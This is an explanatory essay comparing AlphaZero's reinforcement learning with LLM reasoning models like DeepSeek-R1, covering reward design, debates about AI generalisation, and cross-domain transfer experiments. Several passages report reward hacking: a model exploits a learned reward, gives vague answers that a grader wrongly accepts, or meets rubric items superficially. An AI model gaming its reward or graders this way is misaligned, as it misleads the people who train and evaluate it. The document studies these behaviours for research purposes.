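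DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues write that this allowed it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. They also found that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero, which started from this base model, was given no worked examples during reinforcement learning, but its earlier training had included many.

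A prior can also make a solution hard to find. Suppose the model in the ten-step example gives one necessary choice a probability of 0.001 and makes each of the other nine correctly 60% of the time. It now succeeds about once in 100,000 tries, so most groups of 16 contain no success for it to learn from. DeepMind used random noise against this problem in AlphaZero, but text tolerates less noise because a few random tokens can ruin a sentence. In R1's later training, DeepSeek reduced the randomness of the model's choices because more randomness produced incoherent text.

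### Choosing problems without an opponent

Unlike an opponent in self-play, a mathematics problem stays the same, so as the model improves, more and more of its problems become too easy to teach it anything. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}.$$

If the model attempts a problem 16 times, the chance that the attempts include both successes and failures is about 15% when the model's success rate is 1%, 81% at 10%, almost 100% at 50%, and 56% at 95%. The most useful problems are those the model solves sometimes, just as the most useful opponent in a game is one that wins about half the time.

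R1-Zero's progress on MATH, a standard problem set with five difficulty levels, shows how this balance shifts during training. Its accuracy soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. By the end, even problems as hard as those in the top level would have produced many groups with no wrong answers.

Developers can filter out problems that are too easy or too hard. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) dropped questions whose answers all received similar scores, and updated the cut-off as the model changed. Filtering saves computing power but cannot supply new problems once the old ones become too easy. People or other models have to write those, and some researchers train one model to set problems for another.

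### Scoring answers without an exact checker

The need for a checker limited DeepSeek's choice of training questions. They included 26,000 mathematics questions but no proofs, because a program could not easily tell whether a proof was correct. Another 22,000 questions, mostly in chemistry, biology and physics, were multiple choice with four to eight options. A program can mark these exactly, but a model that guesses will earn the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The training then strengthens whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess, which adds noise.

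For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek used a *learned reward model*, a network that predicts which answer a judge would prefer. To train it, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had its chatbot DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times, randomly varying which answer came first. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favour long ones.

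The language model can still exploit flaws in such a reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. When DeepSeek trained for too long with its learned reward, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

After that stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which another language model judges the answers, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. Some of this gain may reflect the preferences of model judges, since DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's format to create the preference data. But in January 2025 R1 also tied for first in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote, so the training had done more than fit R1 to the preferences of model judges.

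#### Model graders and rubrics

A *model grader* is a language model that reads an answer and assesses it, sometimes with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing learned reward models with model graders for tasks that are hard to check. The model being trained also acts as the grader, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human judgements. A risk is that the model will not penalise mistakes in its own answers that it cannot recognise. An answer could also satisfy each item in a rubric with a superficial sentence.

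#### Reference answers

Grading is easier when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that strong language models given such an answer agreed closely with human graders. Handwritten rules did worse, and training with them could produce weaker results as the researchers added more questions with free-form answers. Such rules may reject a correct answer because of its wording. A model grader handles different wordings better, but the model in training may learn to write answers that the grader wrongly accepts, such as vague ones that fit several possibilities. This is called reward hacking, and *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* lists it among the weaknesses of model graders.

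Yu and colleagues computed the reward without a grader. They replaced the model's final answer with the reference answer, then averaged the probabilities the model assigned to the reference answer's tokens after its own reasoning. The average is less sensitive than the geometric mean to one unexpected word, such as a synonym. For example, if a three-token reference answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 changes the average only from 0.54 to 0.55, but changes the geometric mean from 0.18 to 0.32.

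The same averaging can give a high score to reasoning that reaches the wrong conclusion. Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should not take this drug", but the model's reasoning concludes that the patient should take it. If "not" has a probability of 0.01 and the other six words have 0.95 each, the average is still 0.82. Yu and colleagues subtract the score that the reference answer would get without reasoning, which should remove much of the credit for predictable words.

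Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, averaged 44.9 on four tests of general reasoning before training, 54.7 after training with handwritten rules and 56.1 after training with the probability reward. A model from another project that used a trained grader scored 54.8. The probability reward can therefore work about as well as a checker, but it still requires a reference answer, and many tasks have no single correct one.

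### From DeepSeek-R1 to current practice

R1-Zero reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its answers were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate several thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and combined them with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. After training on this mixture, it ran a final stage of reinforcement learning with both exact and preference rewards.

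*DeepSeek-V4* describes a different way to combine skills. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, first by imitation and then with GRPO. It then combines the specialists into a single model using *on-policy distillation*. The single model writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each next token closer to a specialist's.

DeepMind's Gato also learned from specialists, but DeepSeek's specialists have already learned from a huge amount of text. Distillation provides a target for every token, as AlphaZero's search did for every move. But distillation mainly transfers what the specialists have learned, whereas AlphaZero's search kept producing better targets as the network improved.

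*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports no new training algorithm. It attributes the substantive changes in this part of the training to the data, including automated systems that create tasks and the simulated environments in which a model carries them out. In early 2025, R1 had received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to test. DeepSeek's later investment in simulated environments suggests that the supply of tasks limits what developers can train more than the algorithm does.

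Longer tasks also make credit assignment harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that GRPO is becoming standard for training models that use tools, and that it scores a whole attempt at once. One score may then cover hours of searches, commands and edits.

### AlphaZero and reasoning models compared

The table uses R1-Zero as the main example of a reasoning model and notes where later models differ.

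| Feature | AlphaZero | Reasoning model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | Plays, receives a result and adjusts its network | Answers, receives a score and adjusts its network | Alike |
| Exact reward | Win, draw or loss | Matching answer or passed tests; later models also use graders and rubrics | Alike in mathematics and code, different elsewhere |
| Starting point | Random numbers | Base model trained on trillions of tokens | Different |
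| Early exploration | Random games still produce winners | Depends on the prior to produce some right answers | Different |
| Credit assignment | Search gives a target for each move | One advantage covers every token | Different |
| Looking ahead | Tree search with an exact simulator | Usually no tree search, but the model can revise its work as it writes | Different |
| Difficulty | An equal opponent that improves with the program | Developers must find or generate suitable problems | Different |
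| Cost of an attempt | Low, because a computer simulates the game | Low to check in mathematics, high in long software tasks | Partly alike |
| Range of one network | One board game | Any task that fits into text, though not equally well | Different |

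## What has been argued from the game results

People began arguing about what the game results meant for the rest of AI almost as soon as DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. At first they argued about how fast AI could improve and whether success at Go was evidence about broad ability. Since 2025, writers have asked the same questions about reasoning models, and they disagree about which part of the game record matters.

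### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating for years whether one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because a better basic design might improve performance at many tasks at once. Hanson thought broad ability depends on accumulated knowledge and many special-purpose parts, which a whole economy of companies would have to supply.

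In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the first view. Its design was simpler than AlphaGo's. It used nothing that people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. In about two years, Go programs went from never having seriously challenged a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that even a narrow system should not have improved like this if progress had to be slow and needed parts from many suppliers.

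He expected people to object that Go is a closed environment, and answered that it was just as closed for humans, who still took centuries to learn it. That is a fair answer about how fast a system can think, but not about how fast it can practice. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a computer simulated them, whereas a drug trial takes years however fast the researchers think.

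Hanson replied that programmers have had simple, general tools with superhuman performance for decades, such as programs that sort lists or fit lines to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part, so he argued that one more tool is little evidence of how close anyone is to broad ability. He had estimated that human-level breadth might take centuries at past rates of progress.

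One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if AI systems became more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Language models have since provided some of that evidence, but not enough to settle the exchange. A single type of network can write code, translate and prove theorems, which fits Yudkowsky's view of design. But the network learns all this from trillions of words that people wrote, and Hanson attributed broad ability to accumulated knowledge. DeepSeek's recent training, with its separate specialists, graders and simulated environments, also looks more like Hanson's complicated combination than like AlphaGo Zero's four-step loop.

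### What made Go easy, and what practice can buy

In May 2017, a few months before AlphaGo Zero, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the features that made Go convenient for a machine. Go involves no chance, and both players see the whole board. The moves are discrete, so a player chooses from a fixed list. A program can simulate the game perfectly, a game lasts only about 200 moves, and the result is clear and quick to compute. There was also a large collection of human games to learn from, though AlphaGo Zero soon showed that this was unnecessary.

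Competition mathematics shares most of these features. A language model is given the whole problem, chooses each token from a fixed list and receives an exact score, and people have published many solutions. Negotiating a lease has almost none of these features, because the other side hides what it would accept, the talks take weeks, and nobody can restart them to try a different opening.

Later game systems showed that some items on Karpathy's list mattered less than others. Poker programs succeeded despite hidden cards, and OpenAI Five succeeded despite very long matches. All of the successful systems still had a score and an easy way to practise. The list is therefore a useful guide to where reinforcement learning can work directly, but not to whether a model that trains on mathematics will also become better at negotiation.

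François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a different objection in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency" instead, so that a system counts as more intelligent if it learns a wider range of difficult new tasks from less prior knowledge and experience. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition.

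AlphaGo Zero does badly by this standard. Someone who plays ten games of Go a day for 20 years will play 73,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero's short run used 67 times as many. A language model may learn a new task from a handful of examples, but Chollet's measure would also count the vast amount of text it has already learned from.

How a system got its skill may not matter, however, for forecasting AI's effect on the economy. If developers could buy enough practice in every occupation, the resulting model could do a lot of work without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. His argument matters most for tasks that nobody has practised, such as running a company in an industry that did not exist last year.

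DeepMind's AdA complicates the argument because it learned, through an enormous amount of practice, to pick up new tasks in minutes. Training can evidently produce some adaptability as well as skill, at least within one family of tasks. If a system trained this way could learn unfamiliar kinds of work about as quickly as a person does, the distinction between trained skill and intelligence would have little practical importance.

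### The case that the pattern will repeat

Three people made influential versions of this case in 2025. None relied mainly on the history of games, but their conclusions were close to those of the argument by precedent.

#### Ruthenis on skill that stays near the training tasks

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, predicted that reinforcement learning on language models "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He expected it to make models reliable tools for particular tasks, but they would fail when applied to others. He thought using models as judges and letting them reason for longer might help in other domains, but only by a fixed amount.

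Ruthenis expected that by the 2030s language models would be useful products throughout the economy but would not have become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He thought AGI would need a different approach, which he guessed was five to 15 years away. In the comments on the post, he put the probability of this overall forecast at about 80%.

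Ruthenis's main evidence was how uneven the models' abilities were. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but a language model may do the first very well and fail at the second. He concluded that models had learned many individual problems and their close variants, not whole domains. Game agents have failed in a similar way. DQN's score in Freeway halved when some cars changed speed, and KataGo still loses to some versions of the cyclic attack.

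He also argued that reasoning models had not learned a compact method of thinking that they could apply for as long as a problem required. Each new model could reason somewhat further than the last, but each extension required more training. He expected the same for models that carry out long tasks.

Another participant replied that training on many different environments should produce a general skill at long tasks. The CoinRun results give this reply some support, since more varied training helped agents play new levels. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but thought the models would still break down on tasks beyond a certain length. To test this, researchers could train models on an increasing variety of one-hour tasks, then give them eight-hour tasks in a field left out of the training. He would be wrong if success on the eight-hour tasks kept rising as the training became more varied.

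*A Bear Case* makes an exception for mathematics. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. He did not expect longer reasoning to solve all of mathematics, and wrote that his other predictions might fail if it did. Progress in mathematics therefore tests his whole forecast, even though mathematics is easy to score.

#### Harth on long chains of reasoning

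In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (early 2025), Rafael Harth argued that the human brain has separate mechanisms for having a thought and for judging it. A language model, he argued, has only the first, so it must imitate the second by writing a step, reading it back and writing another.

He illustrated this with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four adjacent cards must each have two neighbours whose numbers match, and the other three must each have two neighbours whose numbers differ. One answer is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. It's hard to guess, but a person can find it in a few steps. In April 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed at once and was wrong. A June 2023 version wrote out some reasoning but still usually failed. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle after a long process of checking and trying again.

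Harth thought that this method would improve but had a long way to go. It worked best when the model could check each step. It would be harder to use for judgements that nobody can easily check, such as which research question to pursue, and harder still to use for inventing new concepts. Models can already use concepts like "dietary fibre", but people invented them. Even if progress continued smoothly, Harth's best estimate was that AGI was more than ten years away, perhaps 15. He admitted that the numbers on his scale of reasoning ability were guesses and that a sudden jump was possible.

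A commenter calculated a much shorter time. If models can do mathematical tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and that length doubles every six months, they will reach 64-hour tasks after seven doublings, or three and a half years. Harth answered that he expected models to gain a few steps at a time, not to keep doubling. He added that two or three years might be enough to show whether long reasoning was mostly a single trick that models had now learned. By that estimate, the evidence should be fairly clear by early 2028.

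AlphaZero's results also suggest that a judgement can be learned even when nobody can check it directly. One of Harth's examples is a quiet bishop retreat in chess. AlphaZero learned to play such moves because it could score the finished game and play millions more. In research, the more serious obstacle is that the outcome needed to score a judgement may take years to arrive.

#### Sutskever on weak generalisation

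Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise "dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). He described how a model that may get excellent scores on difficult programming tests can introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first. When the user points out the second bug, the model fixes it by bringing back the first.

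Sutskever's first explanation was that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. His second was that developers might choose training tasks that resemble well-known tests, which would raise the scores more than the underlying ability. The second explanation requires only weak generalisation and a poor choice of tasks, so it could hold even if reinforcement learning doesn't cause narrowness.

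Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student's success depends less on practice. Sutskever thought current models resembled the first student, only more so.

The analogy is limited because a student who spends 10,000 hours on programming contests has less time to learn anything else, whereas a company can give one model the equivalent of 10,000 hours in each of a thousand subjects. Patel similarly suggested that developers could keep adding training environments, though he also asked why skill at programming contests should not carry over to other subjects by itself.

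Sutskever did not think copying more of AlphaZero's method would solve the problem. He expected reasoning models to benefit from a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. But he said this would only speed up learning, and developers could get the same results without one by using more computing power. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His view would look much weaker if models became good at new kinds of work with about as much practice as a person needs, or if larger models closed the gap without a new training method.

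### The case that pretraining changes the outcome

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes" and that game agents had failed to generalize because they started without useful priors.

Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the prior. Researchers spent decades improving algorithms before they realised how much results depended on the environment. OpenAI therefore tried to turn websites and computer programs into game-like environments. Its methods worked for Dota 2 and a robot hand, but they did not come close to mastering ordinary computer use, and agents trained in one domain could not work in another. In Yao's account, the agents lacked the prior knowledge that a language model gains from text. His account is supported by the fact that, without it, an agent would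 almost never find a first correct solution by chance.

In 2019, Yao began using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to play text-based adventure games. His agent needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at one game, and its skill did not transfer to new ones. This matters for the argument by precedent because the agent was still narrow even though it started with a language model's prior.

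Yao's explanation is that the agent could choose a command, such as opening a chest, but could not first reason that a dungeon was dangerous, that it needed a weapon and that a locked chest might contain one. Such reasoning uses knowledge that applies to many games. If an agent can write out its reasoning before it acts, it can apply what it learned from text to a game it has never played.

Adding thoughts to an agent's available actions should make learning harder in theory, because the agent could think endlessly without achieving anything. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding 998 empty boxes reduces that to $1,000. Adding thoughts helps only if the agent has already learned something about how to use them. A language model has, because it was trained on many examples of people thinking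 through problems.

The essay gives a plausible mechanism, but its evidence does not fully support its conclusion. Yao points out that one recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, advanced mathematics and computer use. That could mean that training in one area helps in the others, or that developers have applied the same recipe to each area separately. If they applied it separately, the recipe would be a general method, as AlphaZero's was, but that would not make the models general agents.

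Yao also acknowledged that text provides a better prior for conversation than for controlling a computer or playing a video game. He noted that excellent test scores had not yet changed the economy much, and blamed this partly on the tests. Most tests give a model a series of unrelated tasks to complete alone, while an employee consults other people and becomes more familiar with a project over time.

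Controlled experiments on transfer could distinguish between the two readings of his evidence, provided that both the trained model and the original can write out their reasoning. If the trained model did no better than the original on unrelated tasks, its prior would have made the method more widely useful, but the new skill would not have transferred.

### The case for learning from experience

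*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) treats the game systems as a model for future AI. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They credit human data with giving language models a very wide range of abilities, but predict that the next generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they think progress from human data alone is already slowing.

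They reason that imitation cannot teach a system something no person knows. The best example is AlphaGo Zero, which overtook a network trained to imitate experts. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this view to Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", in which he argued that methods that make good use of more computing power eventually beat those that rely on human insight.

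However, human data can still be a good starting point for a system that then learns by trial and error, as it was for AlphaGo and AlphaStar. Silver and Sutton's position is compatible with Yao's if an agent gets its initial range from text and then surpasses human ability through experience.

A harder problem is where the experience and rewards would come from. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements of the world instead of human judgements. An agent that helps someone get fitter, for example, could learn from that person's heart rate and sleep. This would extend scoring to many tasks that have no correct answer. But such an agent would face problems that AlphaZero did not: the results would take weeks to arrive, many other things affect a person's sleep, and a better measurement does not always mean better health.

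Even if the approach works, skill in one area may not transfer to another. An agent could learn fitness coaching from one set of measurements and crop management from another without either skill improving the other. This argument is mainly about how good an agent can become, while the argument by precedent is about how many things it can do.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (March 2026), the company's reported first funding round was about $1 billion, the largest ever for a European start-up. The money shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works. Better evidence would be an agent that learned mostly from experience and outperformed text-trained models in several practical fields. If such agents succeeded only in simulations, or kept needing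 large amounts of new human data, that would count against Silver and Sutton's idea.

### The case against generality as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, question whether anyone should want a general agent. They argue that people seem general only because they judge themselves on tasks that matter to them. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can play much better. In their view, evolution made humans good at a limited range of tasks and quick to learn within that range.

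They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. This is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. By this standard, AlphaZero's narrowness would matter less than the time and computing power needed to train it on another game.

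Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both statements can be true. The important question for forecasting is whether one system can do most of the work people pay for, which is a much smaller set than all possible problems.

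The case for specialisation also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than every other across all possible problems. But most of those problems have no useful pattern, whereas practical tasks often have a lot in common. For example, contracts and grant applications both require clear writing and attention to detail.

The more the tasks overlap, the less practice one network needs to learn them all. For example, if each of 50 tasks takes 100 units of practice to learn, training a separate network for each takes 5,000 units. If 90 of the 100 units teach skills that every task requires, one network can learn all the tasks in 90 + 50 × 10 = 590 units. If only 10 units are shared, it needs 10 + 50 × 90 = 4,510 units, and the saving could disappear if the tasks interfere with one another.

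In the game experiments, sharing a network helped slightly on DeepMind's three-dimensional tasks but hurt on Atari. Goldfeder and colleagues give good examples of the benefits of specializing, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will fold proteins as well as a specialist. That is plausible, but the two tasks have unusually little in common.

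The paper also criticises language models for a reason that applies directly to long reasoning. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains none is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

At one mistake per thousand tokens, a 6,000-token solution would be correct about 0.25% of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never repairs them. Reasoning models do repair some mistakes, which helps explain how DeepSeek's R1-Zero could write long answers to competition problems and still get most of them right. The calculation better describes tasks in which a mistake is hard to notice or undo, such as sending an email to the wrong client.

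Current training practice does not fully match either side's position, since DeepSeek's specialists all start with broad training on text and are later combined into one model. If the best specialists keep coming from general models, broad training will have proved to be a route to specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues' case would be weaker still if a single combined model matched separate specialists in most fields at a similar cost.

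## Experiments that train in one domain and test in others

Training on mathematics can raise a language model's score in history. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subject areas. The model answered 44.4% of the history questions correctly. A version that another team had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone answered 53.8% correctly.

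No game agent showed anything comparable, but the mathematics problems can't have taught the model any history. They may have taught it to work through the options, or just to answer in the expected form. A base model may ramble or leave out the marker that the scoring program looks for, and then it scores nothing even on questions it could answer correctly. Almost any reinforcement learning corrects this. The chat version of the same model, trained to follow instructions, scores 59.1% in history. A gain over a base model can therefore overstate how much a skill transfers to other domains.

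### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 questions, for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Its six domains are mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic questions include puzzles in which the model works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. In the simulation questions, the model predicts what a short program will do without running it, and in the table questions it reads figures from tables.

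The researchers trained copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, each on 3,000 questions from one domain. They trained another copy on all 18,000 questions. Programs marked the answers right or wrong, except in science, where a small language model compared them with reference answers. The table gives gains over the base model in percentage points. The third column gives the average gain of the five copies trained on other domains.

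| Tested on | Trained on the same domain | Trained on another domain | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| Programming | 9.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 21.7 |

A simple ratio makes the domains easier to compare:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{average gain from training on other domains}}{\text{gain from training on the domain itself}}.$$

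The ratio is 62% (10.6/17.0) for mathematics and 45% for programming, but only 19% for simulation, 18% for tables and 10% for logic. On the house puzzles, training on logic raised the score from 4.1% to 42.2%, while training on any of the other five domains left it at or below 4.7%.

Surprisingly, science scores rose more after training on other domains than after training on science questions. The difference may be chance, because the science test had at most 200 questions, which gives a score near 30% a standard error of about 3 points.

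Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, programming and science improved easily because they were common in the base model's pretraining data, and that training in other domains drew out abilities the model already had. That would support Yao's view that the prior determines how far reinforcement learning generalizes. In less familiar domains, the model needed training in the domain itself, much as a game agent does. But the researchers did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. Difficulty might also explain part of the pattern. Training on tables raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 15.2 points, but raised the score on the harder AIME by only 6.7.

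The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested each copy every ten steps and kept the version with the best average on those same tests. But they found nearly the same pattern with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model.

Training on harder problems in one domain can also lower performance in another. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only the harder mathematics problems, it scored 58.4% on AMC, another mathematics competition, compared with 52.1% after training on the full range. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 73.1%, compared with 82.3% after training on the full range.

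Training on all six domains together did little harm to performance in any of them, unlike training one small network on 57 Atari games. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model, trained on the whole collection, averaged 43.3% on 17 tests, compared with 35.4% for the best comparable open model. On the two tests outside the six domains, Guru scored slightly lower than General-Reasoner, with 35.8% against 39.6% on following instructions and 18.6% against 19.8% on LiveBench, a mixed test. At this size, most of Guru's advantage came from tests in the domains it was trained on.

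### What a wider range of questions adds

General-Reasoner is an attempt to train on a wider range of subjects. Ma and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions from educational websites, in subjects including physics, finance and the humanities. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the full collection, and two more copies on mathematics questions alone. A small language model checked the answers the models gave during training against reference answers.

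| Test | Base model | Mathematics only | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 7 billion parameters | 47.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| SuperGPQA, 7 billion | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.2 |
| Mathematics tests, 7 billion | 34.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 14 billion | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| SuperGPQA, 14 billion | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics tests, 14 billion | 37.0 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, training on mathematics alone produced more than 80% of the gain from training on all subjects. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, it produced 41% of the gain in the smaller model and 56% in the larger. Training on all subjects therefore helped most with specialised material, and it barely lowered the smaller model's mathematics scores.

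MMLU-Pro includes mathematics and physics questions, so it doesn't measure only transfer to distant subjects. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to answer properly. The ordinary chat version of the smaller model scores 57.0% on MMLU-Pro, only 1.9 points below General-Reasoner. The mathematics-only copies probably also trained on fewer questions, in which case the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

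### From mathematics to law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at subjects further from mathematics, including law, finance and medicine. They used 16 sets of questions to compare 18 released models with the models each was trained from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere.

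Individual models varied widely around these averages. Of the 18 models, eight got worse even in their own domain, and six improved outside it. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in programming and 24 elsewhere. Some of the tests may have measured the format of the answers more than their content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting point for one of the finance models, scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the scoring program probably could not read most of the model's answers.

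The developers of these models had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained three copies with GRPO on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on reasoning questions from other subjects.

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics but lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere. It improved at programming, but both it and the copy trained on programming got worse at the group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The researchers conclude that gains carry over between domains with similar reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, and can vanish where the reasoning differs.

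The third copy's results are harder to explain, because it improved at mathematics but got worse at the group of subjects it was trained on. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the elements of mathematical reasoning. That would explain the gain but not the loss. A mismatch between the training questions and the tests seems at least as likely an explanation, since law, medicine and finance have little in common.

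Another weakness is that the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so further training had little to add. The model gained only 3.1 points in mathematics, so a large gain in law would have been surprising. The decline in other domains also depended on the model. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other domains, and both gains were statistically significant.

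### Training on conversation and training on mathematics

Developers usually pair mathematics with exact rewards and conversation with a learned reward model, so differences between the resulting models could come from the questions or the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on different combinations of questions and rewards. Each copy trained on 5,000 questions with proximal policy optimisation.

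The mathematics questions came from competitions, and the mixed questions came from General-Reasoner's collection. The chat questions were ordinary requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics or statistics. In the table, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended answers by having another language model compare each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model.

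| Training questions | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | Check against a reference answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
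| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with exact checks, but training on mathematics left the model far behind in conversation. General-Reasoner did no better in conversation, scoring 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, even though it had trained on 46 times as many questions.

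Neither the chat questions nor the reward model alone accounts for the difference. The reward model improved conversation only slightly when the questions were mathematical, because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in helpfulness. It improved conversation more when the questions allowed many kinds of good answers.

#### How much the asymmetry shows

In the chat experiment, the model may still have received a signal about correctness, because the reward model had learned from a large set of human preferences and people tend to prefer correct answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may therefore reward sound reasoning. It had 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the model in training, but a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results in mathematics, so the larger reward model's knowledge was not essential.

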